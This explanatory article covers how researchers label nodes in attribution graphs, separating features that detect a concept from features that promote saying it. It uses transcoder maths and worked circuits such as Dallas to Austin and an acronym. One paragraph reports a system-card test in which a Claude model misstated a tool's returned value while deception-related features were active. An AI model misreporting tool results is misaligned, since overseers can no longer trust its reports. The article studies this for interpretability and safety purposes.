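# Labeling Attribution-Graph Nodes: Features That Detect a Concept and Features That Promote Saying It

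## Attribution graphs and why their nodes need labels

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps that lead a language model to a particular next word. Its nodes represent things active inside the model while it processes a prompt, and its arrows show how strongly each node affects other nodes and the output. Such graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe a neural network's computations in terms a person can follow. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the current form in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

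A computer calculates the nodes and arrows of an attribution graph, but a person or a second language model labels each node with what it seems to stand for. Anyone who reads a chain of reasoning off the graph relies on those labels.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and starts again. An attribution graph covers one such step.

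At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token in training, and every layer then adds something to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper on which Anthropic's method builds, write the two additions that layer $l$ makes at position $t$ roughly like this:

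$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}$$

$$x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x_{mid}^{(l,t)})$$

The first line is the attention layer. Its heads (indexed by $h$) bring in information from earlier positions, and each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much it takes from each position. The second line is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, a set of neurons that processes each position separately. Both layers only add to the residual stream, so it is always the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' contributions, and a researcher can split it back into those terms. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into logits.

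Most MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron fires on many unrelated things. They seem like the natural nodes for a graph, but a label for such a neuron would have to list those unrelated things. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons.

### Features in place of neurons

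Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem with a transcoder, a wide substitute for one MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output while keeping most of its units, called features, at zero on any given token. People find these features much easier to interpret than neurons. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, a small open model, the researchers saw an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features, a possible pattern in 8 and none in 1. But they judged each feature by the text that made it fire most strongly, so a good score means a person can tell when the feature fires, which is only half of what a label in a graph needs to cover.

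Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

$W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder matrix, with one row per feature. JumpReLU is a threshold function: a value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then adds up the contributions of all features from layers 1 to $\ell$:

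$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the decoder matrix from layer $\ell'$ to layer $\ell$. So the encoder determines when a feature fires, and the decoder determines what the feature does once it has fired. Training minimizes the squared gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty on activity that keeps the features sparse.

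The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer research model with a CLT, and the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. That is a large gap, although these were the harder cases because the team had left out prompts where the model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

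CLT features span layers, which makes graphs shorter. On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, each amplifying the next. The CLT collapsed them into features at layer 1, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The per-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, an interaction missing from the CLT graph. If the real model has this interaction, the CLT graph is less accurate than the per-layer graph.

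### From a prompt to a graph

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the denominators it uses to normalize the residual stream, and the gap between each MLP's true output and the CLT's estimate. They then hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed and add the gaps back in as constants. This construction guarantees that the replacement's output exactly matches the original model's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

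Attention and normalization are frozen so that the input to any feature is a weighted sum of what came before. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. Freezing also causes the method's largest omission, because the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". Their graph for Haiku has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

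The graph has four types of node:

- **Token embeddings**, one for each token of the prompt. Every traceable path starts here.
- **Features**, one node for each position at which a feature is active. A feature that fires at two positions gives two nodes.
- **Reconstruction errors**, the gaps between the CLT's estimates and the true MLP outputs. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.
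- **Output logits**, the candidate next tokens.

An arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ sums all linear paths from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, both directly along the residual stream and through frozen attention heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. The arrow then has weight 2, which is the amount "Dallas" contributes to the total input "Texas" receives before its threshold. A negative weight means that the source reduces the target's input. Each arrow shows only a direct effect; an influence that passes through other features appears as a path of several arrows. Features with zero activation do not appear in the graph, even when the model's answer depends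 on something having suppressed them.

Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, so the algorithm next prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of each arrow's weight and rescales the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1, which gives a matrix $A$. The sum $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$, which equals $(I - A)^{-1} - I$, gives the combined strength of all paths between any two nodes. The algorithm keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. At the default settings, this typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report how this trade-off changes with the pruning threshold. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from remaining nodes that are not errors.

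| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Fifty-five nodes are still hard to follow, and many are near-duplicates, so researchers merge nodes that play a similar role on the prompt into supernodes. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each tuned to different spellings and contexts of the word. Researchers merge them into one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters here, and all three have positive arrows to the same later nodes.

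Grouping features into supernodes is a judgment call, and the researchers did it by hand. They tried clustering the features automatically but found no method that covered the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their supernodes were, and left that for readers to check. Some groupings are loose. For example, the "Michael Jordan" supernode in a graph about basketball includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

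### Who makes these graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but other researchers took up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, and a web interface on Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting the internals of language models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from five organizations, reported more than 7,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia and listed separate implementations by EleutherAI and Goodfire. The library first covered models of one or two billion parameters, but by 2026 PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page listed transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion.

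In 2026, researchers applied the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes images as well as text, with human experts working out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoder tracing to an image generator. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. There has also been progress on the attention problem. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs for a small Qwen model in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. These graphs have a separate node type for attention, with information on why it attends from one position to another.

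Anthropic has also used the graphs in a safety assessment before a release. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491, the right answer. Features related to deception were active, but the attribution graph pointed to a more ordinary explanation. An "ends in 91" feature, from an answer the model had already computed while reading the question, had outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. Relying on the labels of a handful of nodes, Anthropic concluded that the substitution was not intentional deception, although deception features did activate just after the model gave the number.

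Labeling a graph also takes much longer than computing it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a graph takes from seconds to a minute or two on Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Annotating one fully by hand takes a researcher one to two hours, which Patel, Zhang and Hu give in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) as their reason for automating the job.

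### What an annotator sees, and the two meanings of "Texas"

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the screen where most of this work happens. Clicking on a feature shows its activating contexts, which are snippets from a large text collection with highlights where the feature fired. Next to them is a list of the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses through its direct path to the logits. A third pane shows the node's neighbors in the graph, with incoming and outgoing arrows. The snippets and token list are the same for every prompt, but the neighbors are specific to this graph and depend on how heavily it was pruned.

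Some features are easy to label. Many features in early layers fire on one specific word, and many in late layers promote one specific word. Ameisen and colleagues call the first kind input features and the second kind output features, which they give names of the form "say X". The middle layers hold more abstract features that are harder to label, and the annotator may need all three kinds of evidence for them. The token list tends to be less informative for features far from the output.

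An annotator in a hurry could label two different features "Texas". The first, a "Texas" feature, fires on text about the state, including its name, cities and governors. The second, a "say Texas" feature, fires where "Texas" is likely to be the next word, for instance after "the University of", and raises the logit of that token.

On a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features that detect Texas and features that promote saying "Texas" would work against each other. Recognizing Texas helps the model get to "Austin", whereas a push to say "Texas" favors a wrong answer. When Hanna and colleagues gave a prompt of this kind to Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, "Austin" came first with a probability of 44%, but the model still gave "Texas" 4%, which placed it fourth. Both kinds of feature could easily appear in one graph, and a supernode that combined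 them would make the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin look better supported than it is.

Careful annotators have this problem too. The hand-labeled graph that Hanna and colleagues published for the Dallas prompt has a supernode named "capital cities / say a capital city". It contains four features, from layers 7, 16, 17 and 21, and the name does not show which of them detect capital cities and which promote saying one.

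## What triggers a feature, what follows it and what it promotes

One set of learned weights determines when a feature fires, and another determines its effect. A feature can therefore recognize Texas without promoting the word "Texas", or promote the word without recognizing the state. Training adjusts both sets so that the transcoder reproduces the MLP's output, which doesn't require them to concern the same concept. An annotator who checks only what triggers a feature, or only what it promotes, can describe that accurately and still misjudge what the feature does in a graph.

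### Input vectors and output vectors

Ameisen and colleagues give the nodes of a graph input vectors, which determine the arrows into a node, and output vectors, which determine the arrows out of it. A feature's input vector is its row of the encoder matrix. The dot product of this row and the residual stream has to pass the feature's threshold. A dot product is the sum you get by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. For vectors of a given length, it is largest when they point the same way.

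A feature has one output vector, called a decoder, for each layer it writes to. In Anthropic's CLTs, some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly through to the last layer, and most fall in between. So a feature can do somewhat different things at different layers, which a short label won't capture.

A token embedding or a reconstruction error has an output vector but no input vector. An output logit has only an input vector, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines as the token's unembedding vector minus the mean of all unembedding vectors. Subtracting the mean removes any contribution that would raise every logit equally and so leave the probabilities unchanged.

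### From vectors to arrows and logits

These vectors supply the weight $w$ in the arrow formula $A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$. In the simplest case, the source $s$ and the target $t$ are at the same token position, the source has a single decoder $d_s$, and no attention head carries anything between them. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the weight is then the dot product of the source's decoder and the target's encoder $e_t$:

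$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Only the activation $a_s$ depends on the prompt, so the dot product describes how strongly the two features connect in general.

A CLT feature has several decoders, and its output can also travel through attention heads. The full formula is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

The sum starts at the source's layer $\ell_s$ and stops just before the target's layer $\ell_t$, because decoders that write at layer $\ell_t$ or later can't affect the target. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ adds up every linear route from layer $\ell$ at the source's position to the target's layer and position. The decoder vector keeps its direction along the residual stream, but an attention head scales it by the frozen attention weight and transforms it with the matrix that determines what the head copies. A decoder can therefore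 connect to an encoder it doesn't resemble, if a head between them turns the decoder's direction into the encoder's.

The direct logit effect follows the same pattern, with an unembedding vector in place of the target's encoder. For a token $v$ with unembedding vector $u_v$, and $\bar{u}$ for the mean unembedding vector, the effect at the feature's own position is

$$\text{effect}_s(v) = a_s \sum_{\ell \ge \ell_s} d_s^{\,\ell} \cdot (u_v - \bar{u})$$

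apart from a scaling factor that comes from the model's final normalization. The list of promoted and suppressed tokens in the annotation interface ranks the vocabulary by this kind of product. The activation multiplies every token's score by the same number and doesn't alter the ranking, which is why an annotator sees the same list on every prompt.

However, the list describes only what the feature promotes as the very next token after the place where it fires. Suppose a "Texas" feature fires on "Dallas" in the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its list describes the feature's effect on the token after "Dallas", which is already "is" in the prompt. To affect the answer, the feature's output has to pass through an attention head to the final position, and the head may transform it on the way. In their graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues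 found direct arrows from the "Michael Jordan" features to the "basketball" logit that run entirely through attention heads. The arrows count as direct because they pass through no other feature, but a list based on the residual stream alone leaves them out. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports individual MLP neurons that affect later positions.

### Three facts behind one label

An annotator who opens a feature sees a column of snippets with certain tokens highlighted, and it is tempting to read everything off them. Suppose the highlight keeps falling on "the University of", and the next word is usually "Texas". This feature might deserve the name "say Texas", but the snippets alone can't settle it, because a label could refer to any of three facts:

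- **The trigger** is what makes the feature fire, here something like a university name that is still incomplete. The encoder determines it, and activating contexts are good evidence for it.
- **The following token** is the word that comes right after the highlight. The snippets come from existing text, so "Texas" was already on the page before the model processed it, and the feature had no part in putting it there.
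- **The promoted token** is the one whose logit the feature raises. The decoders determine it, and the evidence has to come from the token list, the outgoing arrows or an intervention.

A feature's trigger, the token that follows it and the token it promotes are often related. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so a feature that reliably fires before "Texas" would be useful if it raised the logit of "Texas". The following token is therefore a sensible first guess at the promoted token. But some features suppress the word they usually precede, and others fire before a word only because their trigger tends to come before it.

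A feature from Google's Gemma-2 models shows how far the three can diverge. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examines sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Like a transcoder, an SAE has an encoder and a decoder for each feature, but it learns to reconstruct the same activations it takes as input. One SAE feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", and its list of promoted tokens also consists of spellings of "primary". Amplifying the feature, however, had an effect closer to the word that naturally follows "primary" than to anything on that list. When the model continued the words "She saw a", it wrote about a teacher at a medium setting and repeated "school" at a high setting, as if the previous word had been "primary".

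The list is probably misleading because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. If an early feature writes a vector that signals to later layers that the current word is "primary", that vector also scores highly for "primary" as an output. Consistent with this explanation, Liu and Deng (2026) report in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that many features in Gemma-2's first layers have a coherent token list, while almost none do in Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate input and output matrices. A coherent token list for an early feature in a Gemma graph may therefore just repeat the trigger.

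### Same trigger, opposite effects

A small invented example shows how little activating contexts can reveal about output. Take two features, P and Q, with the same encoder and the same threshold. They always have the same activation, so they fire on exactly the same text and their activating contexts are identical. Now give them opposite decoders, so that the dot product with the unembedding vector for "Austin" is 2 for P and −2 for Q. On a prompt where both have an activation of 3, they change the "Austin" logit by

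$$\text{P: } 3 \times 2 = +6 \qquad\qquad \text{Q: } 3 \times (-2) = -6$$

An annotator who sees only the snippets would give P and Q the same label and might well put them in one supernode, although their effects on "Austin" cancel out. Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction, which rules out this grouping. An annotator has to look at the features' outputs to apply that rule.

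A transcoder is unlikely to learn this exact pair, because the two outputs cancel and the sparsity penalty applies to both. Milder versions do occur. Arora and colleagues write that they often see units in a graph that depend on similar parts of the prompt but push the output in opposite directions, and they designed their automatic grouping method to put such units in separate groups.

Conversely, features with similar effects can have different triggers. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be. Features also tended to become more specialized as the CLT grew. So a "say X" label can correctly describe a feature's effect but leave out when the feature has that effect. This matters little for a graph of one prompt, but it matters to anyone who expects to find the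 same feature on the next prompt.

### Why a chain needs both sides

People usually read an attribution graph as a chain: A activates B, and B activates C. In the simple case without attention, the two arrows are

$$A_{A \to B} = a_A\,(d_A \cdot e_B) \qquad\qquad A_{B \to C} = a_B\,(d_B \cdot e_C)$$

B's encoder $e_B$ appears only in the arrow from A, and B's decoder $d_B$ appears only in the arrow to C. B's activation links the two arrows, because the input from A helps determine how strongly B fires. A label based on the contexts that activate B can explain why A activates B but not why B activates C, while a label based on B's output can explain only the arrow to C.

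A reader is unlikely to notice the gap, because the word on the label seems to explain both arrows. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives an example where this would mislead the reader. One feature fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Both sides are needed to see that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

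In a graph for a sentence about tariffs, this feature might sit between features for trade disputes and a feature that promotes "war". Someone who labeled it "business competition" could explain the incoming arrows but not the outgoing one. The label "war" would be worse, because it suggests that the model connected tariffs to armed conflict. "Business rivalry → say war" is clumsier but accounts for both the incoming and outgoing arrows.

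The "war" feature also shows that one feature can both detect and promote. Every feature has an encoder and at least one decoder, so it has both a trigger and an output. The label "detection feature" means that the trigger is more useful to describe, and "say X" feature means that the output is. A short name is fine for the many features where only one of these is clear, but the "war" feature's trigger and output have clear, different meanings.

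### How much a token list can miss

Even a careful look at promoted tokens can miss most of a feature's effect. The Dallas prompt is a good case, because in the graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for Haiku, "Texas" features feed into "say Austin" features, which raise the "Austin" logit. Here are some invented numbers for one "Texas" node. Its activation is 2. It has a direct weight of 0.1 to the "Austin" logit and a weight of 1.5 into a "say Austin" feature, which has a weight of 0.8 to the same logit. The node's contribution to "Austin" by each route is

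$$\text{direct: } 2 \times 0.1 = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \text{through "say Austin": } 2 \times 1.5 \times 0.8 = 2.4$$

The direct route accounts for 0.2 of a total of 2.6, or about 8%. A token list reflects at most the direct route, and with a weight that small, "Austin" might not appear on it at all. An annotator who relied on the list could conclude that the node has little to do with the answer, even though its main effect is to activate the feature that promotes the answer.

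The figure of 2.4 is the "Texas" node's share of the credit for what happened on this prompt, and removing the node could change the output by a different amount. Suppose "say Austin" has a threshold of 2 and receives 1 unit of input from other nodes. The "Texas" node adds 3, so the feature activates at 4 and contributes 3.2 to the logit. Without "Texas", the input is 1, the feature doesn't activate, and the whole 3.2 is lost. Hanna and colleagues use the term total effect for the change in the model's output when a feature is set to zero, counting all routes.

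A feature's direct effect on the logit is some guide to how much the feature matters, but its influence over all paths, including indirect ones, is a better guide. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They compared three predictors of the change: the feature's activation, its direct arrow to the logit, and its influence summed over all paths. Influence over all paths predicted the change best, followed by the direct arrow and then activation.

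### Why the middle layers are the hardest

Ameisen and colleagues found input features in early layers and output features in late layers the easiest to label, and the formulas suggest why. An early encoder works on a residual stream that is still close to the token embeddings. A late decoder writes to a residual stream that few later layers will change before the unembedding. In both cases one side of the feature is close to the vocabulary, so an annotator can describe it with a list of words.

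Sometimes the weights alone are enough to tell what triggers a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows how much each token would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without looking at any text snippets, they concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames.

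Liu and Deng applied the same idea to the input and output sides of SAE features at every depth. They counted a feature as tied to particular tokens if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that pass this test on the input side is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. On the output side, the share starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer. The percentages depend on cutoffs that the researchers chose by inspecting features, but the trends held when they changed the cutoffs.

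They also tested the output side by setting features with coherent token lists to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Gemma-2 model, then measuring the change in the logit of each feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer, the change was larger than for a comparison feature without a coherent list. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for the comparison features. This is good evidence that the lists contain tokens the features affect. But they compared only the size of the changes, not their direction, so the result doesn't confirm that each feature promotes its top token.

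Arad and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma-2, using 100 random features from each layer. Their input score is the share of a feature's triggering tokens that also appear on its list of promoted tokens. Their output score measures how much the top tokens on that list gain in rank and probability when the researchers amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,". In the first half of the model, input scores are high and output scores are close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Features in between tend to score low on both, and few features anywhere score high on both.

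A feature can have more than one role. It gets a high input score only if it promotes the same tokens that trigger it. A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, yet something must trigger it. The business-competition feature would presumably also get a low input score, although its trigger is easy to describe. Low scores in the middle layers therefore mean that a word list describes these features poorly, but the features may still have a clear function.

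In the middle of a model, a feature's encoder mostly reads what earlier features and attention heads have written, and its decoders mostly act on later features. Neither is closely tied to input or output tokens, so the activating contexts and the token list are often not enough to label the feature without the graph's arrows. The arrows show which other features influence it on a given prompt and which ones it influences. But an annotator who labels a node from its neighbors relies on the neighbors' labels, so one mistake can spread from node to node.

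This work would be useful for the "capital cities / say a capital city" supernode in the hand-labeled Dallas graph. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers. Based on the depths Arad and colleagues report, the supernode's feature in layer 7 more likely detects capital cities and the one in layer 21 more likely promotes saying one. The other two, in layers 16 and 17, are near the boundary, so their depth is little evidence either way. To classify them, an annotator would have to check whether they fire on capitals the text has already named or just before a capital appears, and whether their outgoing arrows lead to "say Austin" or to other features about cities.

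For some features even this evidence is incomplete, because they partly work by changing where the model attends. Liu and Deng point out that a feature's output can affect which earlier positions a token attends to, or how much later positions attend to it, without matching any token on the input or output side. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that fires on tokens following "(B)", which explains little about how the model identified B as the right answer. They then found three features that appear to fire on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The contexts that activate these features show what they detect, but the graph holds attention fixed, so it has no arrows for their influence on where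 the model attends.

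## Labels in hand-traced circuits and the interventions that test them

In the two papers that introduced attribution graphs, researchers labeled the nodes by hand. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. Lindsey and colleagues describe their short feature labels as very rough interpretations that miss a lot of detail. Both teams then tested their circuits by changing feature activations and measuring the effects on later features and the model's answer.

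### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at 98% probability. It might do this in two steps, identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital. Or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training data. The two-step account requires a node between "Dallas" and "Austin" that represents Texas, so it depends on the nodes being labeled correctly.

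Lindsey and colleagues used different evidence for different supernodes:

- **"Capital"** got its label from activating contexts. Four of its features fire most strongly on the exact word "capital". Another also fires in questions about state capitals, including one in Chinese, and yet another fires on words for "capital" in several languages.
- **"Texas"** also got its label from contexts. Its features fire on various subjects related to the state, and each covers something narrower than Texas as a whole. The researchers checked that none was specific to Dallas or Austin.
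- **"Say Austin"** got its label from promoted tokens. One of its features fires on landmarks in central Texas, but the token it promotes most is "Austin".
- **"Say a capital"** needed both kinds of evidence. One feature promotes a variety of US state capitals. A second mostly promotes the capitals of countries, yet fires most strongly on lists of US states and their capitals. A third has a list of seemingly unrelated promoted tokens, but often fires right before a country's capital, such as Paris or Canberra.

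The third "say a capital" feature has the weakest support because its label relies on a following-token pattern, although Lindsey and colleagues say they choose output labels by weighing the promoted tokens, the contexts and the feature's role in the graph together. A feature in Ameisen and colleagues' basketball graph has the opposite problem. It promotes the names of sports, including "lac", the first token of "lacrosse", but the word after the highlight often isn't a sport, even though the name of a sport would usually fit there.

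With these labels in place, the graph has the following main paths:

- "Dallas", with some help from "state", activates "Texas".
- "Capital" activates "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the "Austin" logit. They do so directly and also by activating "say Austin".
- "Dallas" has a shortcut arrow straight to "say Austin".

Because of the shortcut, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with something closer to memorization.

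### What merging "Texas" and "say Austin" would hide

The central Texas landmarks feature belongs with the "Texas" features if judged by its contexts alone. An annotator who relied only on contexts could easily put "Texas" and "say Austin" features in a single supernode and lose the two-step structure.

The arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" would then run between members of the same group and disappear from the simplified graph. The remaining path would be Dallas → Texas/Austin → "Austin", which you'd also expect if the model had memorized a link between the two cities. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" would look the same as the first reasoning step, since both arrows would end at the merged node. The graph would also not show that information about capitals joins the path after the model has represented the state.

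### An acronym built letter by letter

Ameisen and colleagues traced the acronym circuit in their 18-layer research model. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model predicts "DAG" with 99% probability. "Digital" activates "say D_", "Analytics" activates "say _A" and "Group" activates "say _G". The underscores show each letter's position in the acronym. The first two feed into "say DA", and all the paths lead to "say DAG" and the output.

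The feature at one end of this circuit is labeled "digital" because it fires on "digital" and related words such as "digitize", while the feature at the other end is labeled "say DAG" for the output it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues found that the "say DAG" feature fires on several different tokens, always followed by "dag". These contexts have nothing to do with acronyms, and many mention the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, or Mesdag, a Dutch museum. The model's tokenizer marks capital letters with a separate token, so "DAG" and the end of "Riksdag" are the same token. That token both follows the ones the feature fires on and is the one the feature promotes most, which supports the label much better than either fact would alone.

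The label "Say _D" fits its feature less clearly. The feature fires at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D, and many, but not all, of the tokens it promotes would supply that D. Ameisen and colleagues didn't expect a perfect match, because the feature also acts through later features. They tentatively labeled another feature as suppressing acronyms. It fires on the first letter of uppercase strings that don't seem to be acronyms, and the tokens it most strongly suppresses look like pieces of acronyms.

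The tidy sequence "Digital" → "say D" → "say DA" → "say DAG" is also a simplification. For one "say DA" feature, the published graph gives these arrow strengths:

| Source or target | Arrow strength |
|---|---|
| Strongest "Digital" feature → "say DA" | 0.098 |
| Strongest "Analytics" feature → "say DA" | 0.083 |
| Strongest reconstruction error → "say DA" | 0.071 |
| Strongest "say D" feature → "say DA" | 0.054 |
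| "Say DA" → "say DAG" | 0.042 |
| "Say DA" → "DAG" output | 0.042 |

This feature gets stronger input from the word "Digital" than from any single "say D" feature, and it contributes as much directly to the output as to "say DAG". One of its strongest inputs is an error node, which nobody can label. The labels probably describe what each group does correctly, but they don't show a strict order of events.

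### An antonym feature that stands for an operation

The circuit that completes "The opposite of 'small' is" needs another kind of label. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku this prompt in English, French and Chinese, and found similar circuits each time. They divide the computation into an operation (take the antonym), an operand ("small") and a language.

The antonym features are in the middle layers, at the last token of the prompt, and fire right before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective. They help determine what the model does with that adjective, the operand, while a separate group of "say large" features promotes the answer itself. Labeling the antonym features "say an antonym", based on the token that follows, would suggest that they are output features, but they have no fixed list of words to promote because the right antonym depends on the operand.

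The weights would be a poor guide to this distinction. Lindsey and colleagues compared the antonym features with synonym features that play the opposite role on a similar prompt. Every antonym encoder had a positive dot product with every synonym encoder, and the lowest dot product between their decoders was only slightly negative. Features that lead the model to opposite answers can therefore have similar triggers, and their output vectors need not be opposite.

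The features labeled "say large" behave differently across languages. Some are multilingual, though they often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents. Others are language-specific. One feature raises the words for "large" in Romance languages such as French but lowers them in other languages, especially English. "Say large" would describe this feature well in a French graph, but in an English graph it would imply the wrong sign and make one of the paths unintelligible. In that path, English quotation-mark features suppress this feature, which removes its negative effect on the English word and so helps the model answer "large".

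The three circuits share most of their features. Of the 27 features in the multilingual supernodes, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature missing from a pruned graph may therefore still have been active on that prompt.

### Changing features by hand

Both teams tested their circuits with constrained patching. They first ran the original model on the prompt and recorded the output of every MLP layer. They then chose a layer and ran the model again. Up to that layer, they replaced each MLP output with the recorded value plus a multiple of the chosen features' decoder vectors. After that layer, the model computed its MLP outputs as usual.

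This design avoids counting an effect twice. A CLT feature writes to several layers, and what it writes at layer 3 may partly reconstruct something the real model computes from layer 2. If the researchers added the decoder at every layer while the model ran, the change at layer 2 would carry through to layer 3, where they would add it again.

Patching a range of layers prevents anything inside that range from responding to the change. In the acronym circuit, the "Analytics" features mostly act through the "say _A", "say DA" and "say DAG" features, which begin at layer 13. Ameisen and colleagues predicted that the effect on the "DAG" logit would level off before layer 13 and shrink if they extended the patch further, because the patch would then keep the intermediate features' output from changing. The measured effect therefore depends on where the researchers stop patching.

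Intervention strengths are multiples of a feature's original activation. A strength of 1× leaves the feature unchanged, 0 switches it off, and −2× doubles its activation and reverses the sign. Feature activations are never negative naturally, but the researchers often needed negative values to change the answer. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism, so switching them off leaves the rest in place.

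### Removing Dallas and adding California

In the Dallas circuit, inhibiting "Dallas" at −2× turned off the "Texas" and "say Austin" features, while the other groups kept at least 88% of their activation. The model's top answers became "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%), which are still US state capitals but not the capital of Texas. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

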